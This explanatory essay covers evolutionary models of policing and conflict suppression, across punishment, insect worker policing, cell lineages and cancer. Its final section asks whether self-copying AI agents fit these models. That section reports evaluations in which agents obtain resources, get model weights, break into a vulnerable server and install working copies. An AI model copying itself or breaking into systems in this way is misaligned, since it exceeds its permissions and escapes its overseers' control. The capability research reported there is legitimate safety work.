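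A reward of this kind largely avoids the free-rider problem, because members who never punish do not receive it. Suppose that a member gives up 1 unit of benefit to punish, and that this brings a group of 100 strangers 50 units in total, shared equally. The punisher gets back only 0.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off. If neighbours instead responded by treating the punisher better, by an amount worth 2, the punisher would end up 1 better off, although the group as a whole might gain far less than 50.

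Group size does not affect this argument directly, but it probably matters because neighbours have to notice who punishes and treat that member differently, which is easier among 20 members than among 2,000. The argument also requires members to adjust their behaviour to particular partners. Molecules in a cell cannot do this, so the argument cannot replace Frank's model for the earliest groups. The requirement is modest for primates and humans, and the macaques adjusted their behaviour in a similar way when they seldom retaliated against powerful animals.

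### Punishers who wait for company

The first punisher in a population faces its targets alone. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argued in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* that this problem comes partly from how modellers describe punishment. In field studies of small-scale societies, people gossip, agree that someone deserves punishment, and then act together. Punishers in the 2010 model therefore hold back unless there are enough of them.

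Groups of 18 form at random and interact for 25 periods on average. At the start, each punisher sends a costly signal that it is willing to punish. If at least a threshold number of others signal too, the punishers cooperate and then punish anyone who does not. Otherwise they do neither, and the signal is their only loss. Nonpunishers do not cooperate at first, but they do after being punished.

A lone punisher loses 1.5 times as much by punishing once as by cooperating once. When several punish together, each one's loss falls with the square of their number. Four punishers each lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter of the lone punisher's.

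If group members are unrelated, punishers cannot spread when rare, because a rare punisher is nearly always alone in its group and wastes its signal. Above a certain frequency, though, they increase until they reach a stable mixture with non-punishers. They do not take over completely, because a punisher makes a difference only in groups that have exactly enough punishers. In groups with more than enough, it could stop punishing and lose nothing. Average fitness is higher in populations with this mixture than in those without punishers.

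Slight kinship within a group can allow punishment to spread when punishers are rare. Boyd and colleagues used a relatedness between group members of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. (Counting each member as part of its own group, as Frank does, makes it about 0.12.) When the total benefit of an act of cooperation was four times its cost, rare punishers spread if they required one, two or three others to join them. When the benefit was only twice the cost, they did not spread, however many others they required.

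As a rough calculation, suppose each companion of a rare punisher has an independent 7% chance of also being a punisher. The punisher then finds at least three others in about 11% of groups. Let one unit be what an individual loses by cooperating once. The punisher loses 1.5 units by signaling, and success is worth about 55 units over the life of the group if the benefit of cooperating is four times the loss. The expected return is about 6 units, well above 1.5. If the benefit is only twice the loss, success is worth about 12 units and the expected return is about 1.3, which is below 1.5. Requiring four others instead of three cuts the chance of success to under 3%, so punishment with a high threshold is hard to start even when cooperation is very productive.

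If punishers act only when at least three others will join them, at least four of the 18 members punish in the groups where cooperation takes hold, and groups achieve about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring. Selection cannot raise the threshold step by step, because punishers who require more partners cannot spread among those who require fewer.

Free riders on policing do not displace the punishers in the model. Boyd and colleagues introduced members who never punish but cooperate as soon as they see enough signals. These replaced the non-punishers who cooperated only after being punished, and the proportion of punishers stayed about the same. Cooperation would collapse in a group if its number of punishers fell below the threshold, so selection continues to favour punishers when they are scarce. Members who signal and then fail to punish could also invade, unless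 signalling reduces fitness enough that lying brings no net benefit, as it does in these calculations.

Punishment can still get started in larger groups. Boyd and colleagues found that rare punishers could spread in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness if cooperation was somewhat more productive. In this model, the number of willing punishers matters as well as their proportion, because each additional one lowers the burden on the rest. Without that reduction, punishment would have to be much more common before selection could maintain it.

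## Policing that shifts reproduction: worker insects

In the models so far, members police because their group then has more to share, or because others treat them better for it. A worker bee that eats another worker's egg can gain even if her colony raises no more young, because the males it raises are then more closely related to her.

### Whose sons a worker should help to raise

In ants, wasps and honeybees, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a male has only one copy of each gene, from his mother, while a female has two, one from each parent. This also means that workers in many species can have sons without mating.

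A worker's relatedness to a male is the chance that, for any one gene, she carries the same copy as he does. It is 1 for her own son, because all his genes come from her. It is 1/2 for the queen's son, because he and the worker each inherited one of the queen's two copies at random.

Another worker's son has one of his mother's two copies. Half the time it is the copy she got from the queen, which the first worker shares with a chance of 1/2, and this contributes 1/4. Otherwise it came from his mother's father, who had only one copy to give, so the first worker has it whenever the two workers have the same father. If the queen has n mates who father equal numbers of daughters, the chance of that is 1/n, which contributes 1/(2n). Workers therefore gain by replacing other workers' sons with the queen's if

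1/2 > 1/4 + 1/(2n)

which holds when n is greater than 2. If the mates father unequal numbers, n is the effective number of mates, defined so that 1/n is still the chance that two workers have the same father. A queen with three mates who father 80%, 10% and 10% of her daughters has an effective number of only about 1.5, so her workers should not police on these grounds.

In this simple version, one surviving worker's son replaces one queen's son. Frank also let each worker's son replace m of the queen's sons, in which case policing spreads when m/2 is greater than 1/4 + 1/(2n). The table gives the result for three numbers of mates.

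| Effective number of mates | Relatedness to queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Result if the exchange is one for one | Lowest m at which policing spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | workers should not police | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no effect either way | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | workers should police | 0.6 |

Workers in a honeybee hive should police even if only seven of the queen's sons replace every ten workers' sons they destroy. Each worker would still do best by laying eggs herself, because her relatedness to her own sons is 1. As in Frank's basic model, selection can favour both competing and policing in the same individual.

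### How this differs from restoring group output

If policing replaces males one for one, it changes only whose sons a colony raises, so it can spread only if the police are more closely related to some of the young than to others. Strangers who all breed are equally unrelated to one another's offspring, so they gain nothing by replacing one neighbour's young with another's. In Frank's basic model, by contrast, policing can evolve among strangers because each has a share in the group's output.

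Low relatedness among members favours both kinds of policing, but for different reasons. In Frank's basic model, distant kin compete more fiercely, which leaves more damage to prevent. In a bee colony, when the queen mates with more males, a worker becomes less closely related to other workers' sons, while her relatedness to the queen's sons stays at 1/2. This comparison does not depend on how many eggs the workers lay or how much harm their laying does.

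The simple condition also leaves out any loss to the workers who police. Narraway (2010) pointed out in *The hidden cost of altruistic policing* that these workers are less likely to lay eggs. When policing is rare, some workers' eggs survive, so a worker who polices instead of laying misses a chance to have sons.

### When policing changes what the colony produces

Ratnieks's 1988 model tracked a gene for policing through a population and included policing's effect on colony efficiency, the rate at which a colony produces young queens and males. According to Olejarz and colleagues, Ratnieks expected policing to raise efficiency because workers could do it while cleaning cells and could recover some of the energy in the eggs they ate. If the gain was large enough, policing could evolve even if queens mated once. If policing lowered efficiency, it might fail to evolve even if queens mated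 with three males, but Ratnieks thought this unlikely.

Olejarz and colleagues found that very small changes in efficiency could reverse the rule based on the number of mates. In one example, the queen produces 99% of the males when half of the workers police and 100% when all do. If the queen has one mate, policing spreads when it raises colony output by 0.1% with half of the workers policing and by 0.31% with all of them policing. In a similar example with three mates, policing fails to spread if it lowers output by 0.1% when a third of the workers police and by 0.21% when half do. With two mates, policing spreads if it raises output at all when half of the workers police.

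These thresholds are small because a new policing gene can come from either the queen or her mate, with opposite effects. Under single mating, if it comes from the queen, half of her daughters police, and the gene gains because her sons carry it more often than her daughters' sons do. If it comes from her mate, all the workers police, and the gene loses because only workers' sons can carry it. When half the workers can remove nearly as many eggs as all of them, the gains and losses almost cancel, so a slight change in output decides whether the gene spreads. If policing by half of the workers still left a quarter of the males as workers' sons, the required increase in output would be about 7% rather than about 0.3%, assuming output rises in proportion to the number of police.

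Gains of a few per cent are plausible, because workers that lay eggs do little other work. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) cites three wasp species in which queenless colonies, where workers lay, produced between 50% and 75% as much as equally large colonies with a queen. These figures are for widespread laying, and losing the queen may also have affected output in other ways. Olejarz and colleagues noted that there are few reliable measurements of how policing itself affects output.

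### Egg removal in honeybees and wasps

Ratnieks and Visscher compared the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid honeybee eggs in 24 trials with 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, against 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. Many queen-laid eggs disappeared too, so the useful figure is relative survival. A worker-laid egg was about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), who give these counts, obtained similar figures from a three-day test and by comparing workers' share of male eggs with their share of adult males.

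They then asked whether workers in species with stricter policing are less likely to try to reproduce. They compared the honeybee with nine wasp species, the only species with all the data they needed, and counted a worker as reproductive if dissection showed a well-developed egg in her ovaries. The table gives their figures. The percentage of eggs killed compares the survival of workers' eggs with that of queens' eggs.

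| Species | Relatedness among workers | Workers' eggs killed | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
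| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers were reproductive where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94), and more were reproductive where workers were more closely related (0.82). If relatedness led workers to restrain themselves, closer relatedness would instead go with fewer reproductive workers. That pattern does appear in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops and workers raise a last batch of males (−0.79). Wenseleers and Ratnieks concluded that policing accounts for most of the restraint in today's insect societies, but that high relatedness was probably necessary for worker behaviour to evolve in the first place.

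The correlations held after a correction for shared ancestry, but ten species, nine of them wasps, are a small sample. The link between relatedness and the effectiveness of policing was weaker (−0.60), with a one-sided p-value of 0.03, or about 0.07 two-sided. Queens also do some or all of the egg-eating in six of the ten species. The condition on workers' relatedness does not apply to them, because a queen is always more closely related to her own sons than to her daughters' sons. In the Saxon wasp, the Norwegian wasp and the paper wasp, workers were no less likely to be reproductive when a queen was present, so policing in those species seems to deter almost no workers from reproducing.

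Queenless colonies also provide a rare test of Frank's model of competition without policing. Wenseleers and colleagues showed that in a colony that raises only males, the proportion of workers who should lay is 1 − r, as in Frank's model, provided that output falls linearly as more workers lay. This gives 25% for the paper wasp, where 26% of workers were observed to lay, but 70% for the honeybee, where 36% were. Most of the other species also fall below the prediction. That would follow if the first workers to stop working reduced output by more than a linear decline implies, but the queenless data alone are not enough to confirm this.

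### When laying eggs becomes futile

*When Resistance Is Useless* works out how effective policing must be before workers stop laying eggs. It assumes a fixed level of policing.

Suppose one worker in a honeybee colony of 35,000 starts to lay and stops working. The queen lays about 25 times as many male eggs as this worker. Without policing, the worker would replace about 4% of the queen's sons with her own, while the colony would lose only one 35,000th of its output. Weighted by relatedness, the gain is about 640 times the loss. Selection therefore favors laying unless policing is more than about 99.8% effective, meaning that other bees kill so many of her eggs that they survive less than 1/640 as often as the queen's. In the hornet, where a colony has about 400 workers, the threshold is 97.7%.

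The model predicts that, without policing, about 56% of workers would lay eggs in the honeybee, 33% in the common wasp and 19% in the hornet. Kinship alone cannot explain the much lower numbers in the table. In the hornet and the common wasp, measured policing is above the threshold, and few workers are reproductive.

The honeybee fits less well. Its measured policing of 98.4% lets workers' eggs survive about ten times as often as the threshold allows. At that level, the model predicts that nearly half of the workers should lay, but fewer than one in a thousand has active ovaries, so something else must discourage them. Wenseleers and colleagues mention that honeybees also attack laying workers, though nobody knew how much this reduces laying. The model leaves out these attacks and counts only the labour lost when workers lay.

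The model also predicts that more workers will lay eggs in larger colonies, because each then competes mainly with other workers rather than with the queen. *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee*, a 2025 experiment on bumblebees, found that workers' ovaries were more active in colonies kept at 90 workers than in colonies kept at 30. This agrees with the prediction, but crowding or the amount of brood may also have caused the difference.

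Larvae face a similar choice between becoming workers and becoming queens. Honeybee workers control it by giving most larvae too little food to become queens, and only about one in 10,000 does. Ratnieks and Wenseleers predict in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that roughly half would become queens if larvae could choose. Larvae of *Melipona* stingless bees come close to having that choice, because queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells with similar amounts of food. Up to 20% of female *Melipona* larvae become queens, close to the prediction of 20% for species that mate once. That is far more queens than the colony can use, and workers soon kill the surplus.

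### Policing where relatedness does not predict it

According to Olejarz and colleagues, biologists had by 2016 found worker policing in every species they had studied with multiply mated queens, and in about 20% of those with singly mated queens. In the singly mated species with policing, workers kill other workers' eggs even though they are more closely related to those eggs than to the queen's. Olejarz and colleagues criticized biologists for counting policing under multiple mating as support for the relatedness theory while explaining away policing under single mating as the result of other benefits.

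Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested the theory with genetic data on who produced the males in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. After allowing for shared ancestry, they found no significant link between workers' relatedness to the males and the proportion of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those species, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that the damage caused by worker reproduction must be an important reason for policing.

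A larger comparison by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, which Ratnieks and Wenseleers summarise, did find a link between relatedness and workers' reproduction. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Hammond and Keller's sample was poorly suited to showing how rare workers' sons are where relatedness favours policing, because it had at most seven such species, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that queens produce most of the males even where workers should prefer other workers' sons. Relatedness therefore predicts well where workers' sons will be almost absent, but does not explain well why they are uncommon elsewhere.

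Comparisons between closely related wasps are also mixed. In the red wasp, whose queens have few mates, *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* found much less worker policing than in other wasps of its genus, as the theory predicts. In the Saxon wasp, a study of nine colonies reported more policing where the queen had mated with more than one male, but a later study found no such difference.

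Biologists have proposed several explanations for policing that relatedness to males does not predict:

- **Colony output.** Attacks on laying workers may force them back to work, and egg-eating may leave them less reason to lay.
- **The sex ratio.** Under a singly mated queen, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, so they gain if the colony raises more females. Eating male eggs is a cheap way to reduce the number of males. *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing* (2001) explored this possibility.
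- **Egg quality.** Honeybee workers may remove other workers' eggs because many of them are not viable. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this, because honeybees do not remove dead eggs laid by the queen, and because queenless colonies raise large numbers of workers' sons.
- **Rivalry.** In some species the workers that eat eggs also lay their own, so each may be clearing the way for her sons. Ågren and colleagues do not count policing that is only a by-product of such competition as enforcement in the strict sense, although it still makes the colony more cooperative.
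- **Mistaken identity.** A 2024 study of a carpenter ant with singly mated queens, *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, suggested that workers may simply destroy any unfamiliar egg. Established workers took about 60 days without a queen to begin laying, and many groups had not laid after 160 days. Workers that almost never lay when the queen is present give police nothing to do.

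Several of these explanations could apply in one species, and egg removal looks much the same under all of them, so counting destroyed eggs cannot tell them apart. Better evidence would come from measuring what the colony produces with and without policing, and checking whether the policing workers lay eggs themselves.

### Honeybee lineages that escape policing

Egg-eating works only if workers can tell their sisters' eggs from the queen's. In some rare honeybee lineages, which biologists call anarchistic, many workers lay eggs that survive, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble the queen's. Some workers of the Asian honeybees *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana* instead avoid policing by laying eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen, where workers no longer police.

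The most destructive case is the Cape honeybee of southern Africa. Its workers can produce daughters without mating, which workers of other honeybee subspecies almost never do. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape bees to northern South Africa, where colonies belonged to another subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, linked the move to the widespread death of managed colonies there.

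Experiments described in an American Bee Journal article show how the invaders escape policing. When researchers mixed the two kinds of bee, Cape workers removed eggs laid by *scutellata* workers, but neither kind removed eggs laid by Cape workers, probably because those eggs chemically mimic a queen's. Inside a host colony, the invaders live for a long time, do not forage and take over all reproduction. The host workers feed them until the colony dwindles and collapses, according to *Cape Honey Bee*.

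The invaders' daughters are near-copies of their mothers, and the parasites across the region appear to descend from a single Cape worker. The parasites are unrelated to their hosts, so nothing restrains them from exhausting a colony, as long as some of them reach another colony first.

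## Policing against copying errors inside a clonal group

The Cape bees that ruin a colony come from outside it, but a group that grows from a single founder by copying, as an animal's body grows from a fertilised egg, has no outsiders. Relatedness starts close to 1, so Frank's condition for policing, r < 1 − c, holds only if the cost of policing, c, is close to 0. Yet animal bodies have many mechanisms that restrain cells which multiply too fast, including an immune system that kills some of them.

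Copying errors create competition that Frank's model leaves out. When a cell divides, one of the new cells may lose a gene that held back its growth, and all its descendants inherit the loss. Relatedness calculated from the family tree does not capture this difference between cells. Suppose every group starts from a normal cell and ends up with 2% fast-dividing mutants. All the groups then have the same average competitiveness, so by Frank's definition relatedness for this trait is close to zero in a large group, even though the cells share practically all their other genes. Mutants bear the full harm they cause only when one of them founds a group, because only then do they live mainly among other mutants.

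### Buss and Maynard Smith

In many animals, the germline (the cells that will form eggs and sperm) separates from the other cells, the soma, within the first few divisions. A fast-dividing variant that arises later in the soma cannot reach the next generation. Buss thought that this early separation, along with other controls on cell lineages, made complex animals possible.

Maynard Smith replied that self-restraint is enough when a body starts from a single cell, but his argument depends on mutations being rare. If they are, a body contains only the few variants that have arisen in its own lifetime, and a liver cell passes on its genes best by helping the germ cells. On this view, bodies did not need an early germline to prevent conflict between their cells, though it may be useful for other reasons.

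Both accepted that mutants arise and that a single-cell start helps, but they disagreed about whether enough mutants arise in one lifetime to matter. Comparisons between species partly support each side. According to Ågren and colleagues, species that must be multicellular have evolved only where groups form clonally, so a single founder seems to be necessary. Plants set aside their reproductive cells late and still grow very large, so an early germline is not always necessary. Neither fact shows whether a single founder is sufficient.

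### How many mutants arise in one generation

If each copying produces a mutant with probability u, a lineage stays normal through k rounds of copying with probability (1 − u)^k. When ku is small, this is about 1 − ku, so the expected proportion of mutants is about ku. With a mutation rate of 0.001, which is high but keeps the arithmetic simple, 20 rounds produce about a million cells, of which about 2% are expected to be mutants.

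That figure applies when mutants divide at the normal rate. If they divide b times as fast, a mutant that arises in round x ends up with 2^((b − 1)(k − x)) times as many descendants as a normal cell of the same age. Early mutations therefore do most of the damage. The table shows the results for a mutation rate of 0.001.

| Rounds of copying | Approximate number of cells | Mutants, no advantage | Mutants, dividing 10% faster | Mutants, dividing 30% faster |
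|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 thousand | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1 million | 2.0% | 4.1% | 22% |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 3.9% | 18% | 95% |

An advantage of 30% is plausible, since biologists have measured differences that large between cell lineages in some plants. A body's size also understates the number of rounds of cell division, because bodies replace cells that die. Michod (1997), in *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Individuality*, cites an estimate of about 400 divisions between a fertilised egg and a man's sperm, compared with about 20 for a woman's egg.

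### Michod and Roze's model

Richard Michod, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Arizona, turned this arithmetic into a model of evolution in a series of papers from 1996 to 2001, the later ones with Denis Roze. In its simplest form, for organisms with one set of chromosomes, it works as follows:

- A group starts from one cell, which is either cooperative or a cheat.
- The cells divide for a time t, long enough for a cooperative cell to go through t rounds.
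- At each division, a cooperative cell becomes a cheat with probability μ. Cheats never change back, because a mutation can destroy a complex ability much more easily than restore it.
- Cheats divide b times as fast as cooperative cells.
- An adult group of k cells, of which a proportion f are cooperative, leaves offspring in proportion to k(1 + βf), where β is the benefit of cooperation.
- Each offspring is a single cell drawn at random from the adult group.

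When mutation is rare enough to ignore, cooperative cells can increase in a population of cheats if

1 + β > 2^((b − 1)t)

The left side is how much more a group of cooperators produces per cell, and the right side is how much larger a group of cheats grows in the same time.

This inequality also compares the speeds of selection within and between groups. In each generation of groups, cheats gain (b − 1)t extra doublings over cooperative cells, whereas the group benefits from cooperation only once, when it is adult. If β is 3, cooperation multiplies the group's output by four, equivalent to two doublings. Cheats that divide 10% faster cancel that in 20 rounds, and cheats that divide 5% faster cancel it in 40. Michod compares their advantage to compound interest. The more often cells divide before the group reproduces, the smaller the advantage cheats need to destroy cooperation.

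With a β of 2 and cheats that divide 5% faster, Michod found that cooperation stays common up to about a billion cells and then collapses. In organisms with two sets of chromosomes, it starts to decline earlier, at around a million cells, but more gradually. Michod concluded that the high relatedness that comes from starting as a single cell does not protect large bodies. For small bodies, the model supports Maynard Smith's view, since few mutants have time to accumulate.

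The collapse depends partly on the questionable assumption that a larger group leaves more offspring. This favours groups full of cheats, which grow larger, but a person with a large tumour does not have more children. Michod noted that a fixed adult size would take this advantage away from cheats, and suggested that fixed size may have evolved for that reason. The mutation rates are also high. Most of the later calculations apply a μ of 0.003, roughly the rate for a whole microbial genome, to one gene that stands for every cooperative function. But the size of the cheats' advantage matters more than the mutation rate. Even at a μ of 0.00001, an advantage of about 10% was enough to threaten cooperation in bodies of a billion cells.

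### When alleles that limit conflict spread

Michod and Roze added a second gene to find out whether groups could evolve protection. One version, or allele, leaves development unchanged, and the other changes it in a way that limits conflict. If cells reproduce asexually, the new allele spreads when a group founded by a cooperative cell that carries it leaves more cooperative offspring than a group founded by a cooperative cell without it. If they reproduce sexually, the condition is stricter because the allele sometimes ends up among cheats.

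Policing is the simplest case. Cooperative cells spend time and energy on monitoring others, which reduces the cheats' advantage, b, but also reduces the benefit of cooperation from β to some lower value β′. The number of cooperative offspring is k(1 + βf) multiplied by f. Since kf is the number of cooperative cells in the adult, which policing does not change, only the factor 1 + βf matters. If policing raises the proportion of cooperative cells from f to f′, it therefore spreads when

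β′f′ > βf

The proportional loss in the benefit of cooperation has to be smaller than the proportional gain in cooperative cells.

The table above gives the values of f. In a group that copies for 10 rounds, policing that completely removes a 10% advantage can spread only if it uses up less than 0.4% of the benefit of cooperation. This limit rises to 2.1% for 20 rounds and 14% for 40, provided that cooperation is valuable enough to survive in such a large group. Policing among clones therefore brings very little benefit in a small group, but the benefit becomes large as the group goes through more rounds of copying before it reproduces.

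In programmed cell death, a damaged cell kills itself instead of being held back by others. In the model, the allele directly reduces the division rate of mutants and again lowers β, so the condition for it to spread has the same form. The gain can be larger, however, because cell death removes the mutants themselves, while policing that removes the cheats' advantage still leaves the mutants that copying errors produce. With 20 rounds, a μ of 0.003 and cheats that divide 5% faster, such policing can spread while reducing the benefit of cooperation by up to 2.4%, and cell death that stops every mutant immediately can spread while reducing it by up to 7.5%.

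Michod and Nedelcu, in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions*, studied cell death in groups that reproduce sexually and found lower limits, of around 2% to 4%. They also found that an allele that kills cheats cannot spread once cheats divide more than about 7% faster than other cells. By then cooperative cells have disappeared from the population, so killing cheats only makes the group smaller. This kind of protection therefore has to evolve while cooperation still exists.

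Cell suicide can also evolve in response to mutations that harm both the cell and the group, if it reduces fitness by a small enough amount. Its presence in a species therefore doesn't prove that it evolved to control selfish cells, though biologists often assume it did.

### Setting the germline aside

A germline limits conflict by reducing the number of copying rounds between one founder and the next. In an example from Michod (2022), *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, cells divide 40 times, cheats divide 10% faster, μ is 0.003 and β is 30. A new allele sets aside a germline that divides only five times.

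Without a germline, about 41% of the cells in an adult group founded by a cooperative cell are cheats. So many of the group's offspring start life as cheats that only about 6% of groups in the population have a cooperative founder. With a germline, cheats make up about 1.7% of the reproductive cells, and about 96% of groups have a cooperative founder. The germline can spread even if it reduces a group's output by nearly 40%.

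The example exaggerates the need for a germline because it also assumes that cheating groups grow larger and therefore produce more. If size made no difference to output, roughly 57% of founders would be cooperative without any germline. Setting one aside would still be a large improvement, but cooperators would not be nearly extinct without it.

*Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality* (Michod, Nedelcu and Roze, 2003) shows that the best time to separate the germline depends on how many body cells the group loses by doing so. If it loses only the germ cells themselves, it does best by setting aside one cell at the first division. If it loses all the body cells that the reserved cell would have produced, an intermediate time is best. A cell reserved at the first division would have produced half the body, one reserved at the second a quarter, and one reserved at the seventh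 less than 1%. With this larger loss, in the 40-round example, a germline set aside at the first division could not spread, one set aside at the second could, and the best time would be around the seventh.

The green alga *Volvox carteri*, a hollow ball of 2,000 to 4,000 small cells and up to 16 large reproductive ones, separates its germline at the ninth division. This is compatible with an intermediate best time for separation, although the alga's need to keep swimming while it reproduces also affects how it develops. The small cells never divide once the embryo is complete. Michod and colleagues point out that nobody has found a cancer-like mutant in which these cells multiply but cannot found new colonies. They suggest that this security has limited the lineage's scope for further evolution. *Volvox carteri* has two types of cell, whereas the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with only 959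 body cells, has more than 20.

Critics have objected that these models assume what they should explain. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr argued that the groups can already produce offspring groups at the start, and Ellen Clarke warned against treating traits such as policing and a germline as both causes and results of selection on whole organisms. Michod replies that the groups at first differ in output only because they contain different mixtures of cells, and that the protective allele is absent until a mutation introduces it. This answers the charge of circularity about policing but does not explain how cells came to live in groups with a regular life cycle, which the models take as given.

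### Cancer

A germline protects the next generation from cheats, but not the body in which they arise. In Michod's example, 41% of the cells outside the germline are still cheats after the germline has spread. In Lachmann et al.'s (2003) description of cancer, a cell that copies itself faster spreads through the body, often at the organism's expense, and nearly all the genes inside it benefit equally from the faster copying.

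Cancer also shows that selection can act much faster among cells than among bodies. In a human generation of about 25 years, a cell lineage that divides once a week goes through about 1,300 rounds of division, while selection among human bodies acts once. Protection against cancer must therefore be in place when a body starts to grow, because the population cannot evolve a response to a tumour while the tumour is evolving.

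Ågren and colleagues review several kinds of protection. DNA damage can trigger a cell's suicide. Many mutations that promote tumours in blood stem cells also make those cells more likely to turn into types that no longer divide, so healthy stem cells replace them. Tissues can push out clumps of cancerous cells, and the immune system attacks tumours. Only expulsion and immune attack are policing in the strict sense, because other cells suppress the cancerous ones. Ågren and colleagues call the rest self-enforcement.

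A tumour normally dies with its host, however well it grows. The facial cancer of the Tasmanian devil is an exception because its cells pass from one animal to another. Devils vary so little in the genes by which the immune system recognises foreign tissue that they often fail to reject the cells. Like the Cape bee, this lineage can exhaust one host and then spread to another, although devils now seem to be evolving resistance.

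### Body size and the elephant's extra genes

Nunney and Muir (2015) note in *Peto's paradox and the hallmarks of cancer* that comparisons between species do not show far more cancer in large animals than in small ones, even though large animals should get far more if every cell carries some risk of becoming cancerous. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Nunney (2012) argues in *The real war on cancer* that natural selection explains it, by favouring stronger cancer suppression when more animals die of cancer before they reproduce.

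The argument rests on the idea that a cell becomes cancerous only after several mutations have each disabled one of its controls. Suppose a cell has three controls and, by the age of breeding, a 1 in 10,000 chance of having lost any given one. One cell in a trillion will have lost all three. An animal with a billion dividing cells then has a 1 in 1,000 risk of cancer, so a fourth control could save at most one animal in 1,000 and would not spread if it reduced reproduction by more than 0.1%. An animal with a trillion dividing cells would develop one cancer on average before it breeds, and about 63% of such animals would get at least one. A fourth control would cut the average to 1 in 10,000, and selection would favour it even if it greatly reduced reproduction.

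The explanation also predicts that larger individuals within a species will get more cancer, because they have the same controls as smaller ones. Nunney (2018), in *Size matters*, found this in people, whose cancer risk rises by about 10% for each extra 10 centimetres of height. According to a UC Riverside news release (2018), large dog breeds also get more cancer than small ones. Breeders produced these size differences too recently for much extra suppression to evolve.

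In 2020 Nunney compared five explanations of Peto's paradox by calculating how much each mechanism would have to change to keep cancer rare in animals from mice to blue whales. Slower metabolism in large animals could not explain the paradox alone. Better policing by the immune system, or a lower mutation rate, would have had to improve far beyond anything biologists have observed. Stronger genetic controls inside cells fitted the evidence best. If that is right, large bodies rely mainly on each cell restraining its own growth, and less on cells policing one another.

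Elephants are the best-known example. They have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps make damaged cells kill themselves, where humans have one. After DNA damage, elephant cells kill themselves much more often than human cells, and cancer kills a smaller proportion of elephants than of people. Extra copies should make this control harder to lose, because a mutation that disables one copy leaves the others. But most of the extra copies are shortened, and biologists still disagree about how many of them work. Evidence from one species is also not enough to show that the copies are the reason for its low cancer rate, and whales, which are larger still, have duplicated other genes connected with cancer.

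The paradox has become less clear-cut in the 2020s. Some surveys of animals that died in zoos found no relationship between body size and cancer, while others found more cancer in larger species. Any increase is tiny compared with the difference in the number of cells, so large animals must still have stronger protection per cell than small ones.

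## Whether self-copying AI agents fit the models' assumptions

Frank's model can describe molecules, cells or animals, because it refers only to members that copy themselves and share a resource. It could describe software too, if the software met four conditions:

- Members make copies of themselves, and the copies resemble them.
- Members differ in competitiveness and policing effort, and their copies inherit the differences.
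- Members live in groups, and more productive groups leave more descendants.
- Traits spread or disappear according to their effect on the number of descendants.

As of late 2026, AI agents meet the first condition in tests. They meet the second only in part, and the third hardly at all. Researchers disagree about how close the agents are to meeting the fourth.

An AI agent is a language model running inside a harness, a program that lets it use tools such as a command line. A full copy consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the harness and the agent's instructions, all running on another computer.

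### Copying, and finding somewhere to run

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divided self-copying into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on another computer, and staying there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. RepliBench tested each ability separately, so it did not show whether one agent could carry out the whole sequence. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark, also measures whether copies persist and work in different computing environments.

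Air and colleagues combined the steps in one test in 2026. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model and its harness there, and get the new copy to respond. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Released | Attempts | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
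| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open weights | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Some of the success rates are also higher because they leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times in 82 runs, and its success rate would be 15% if refusals counted as failures.

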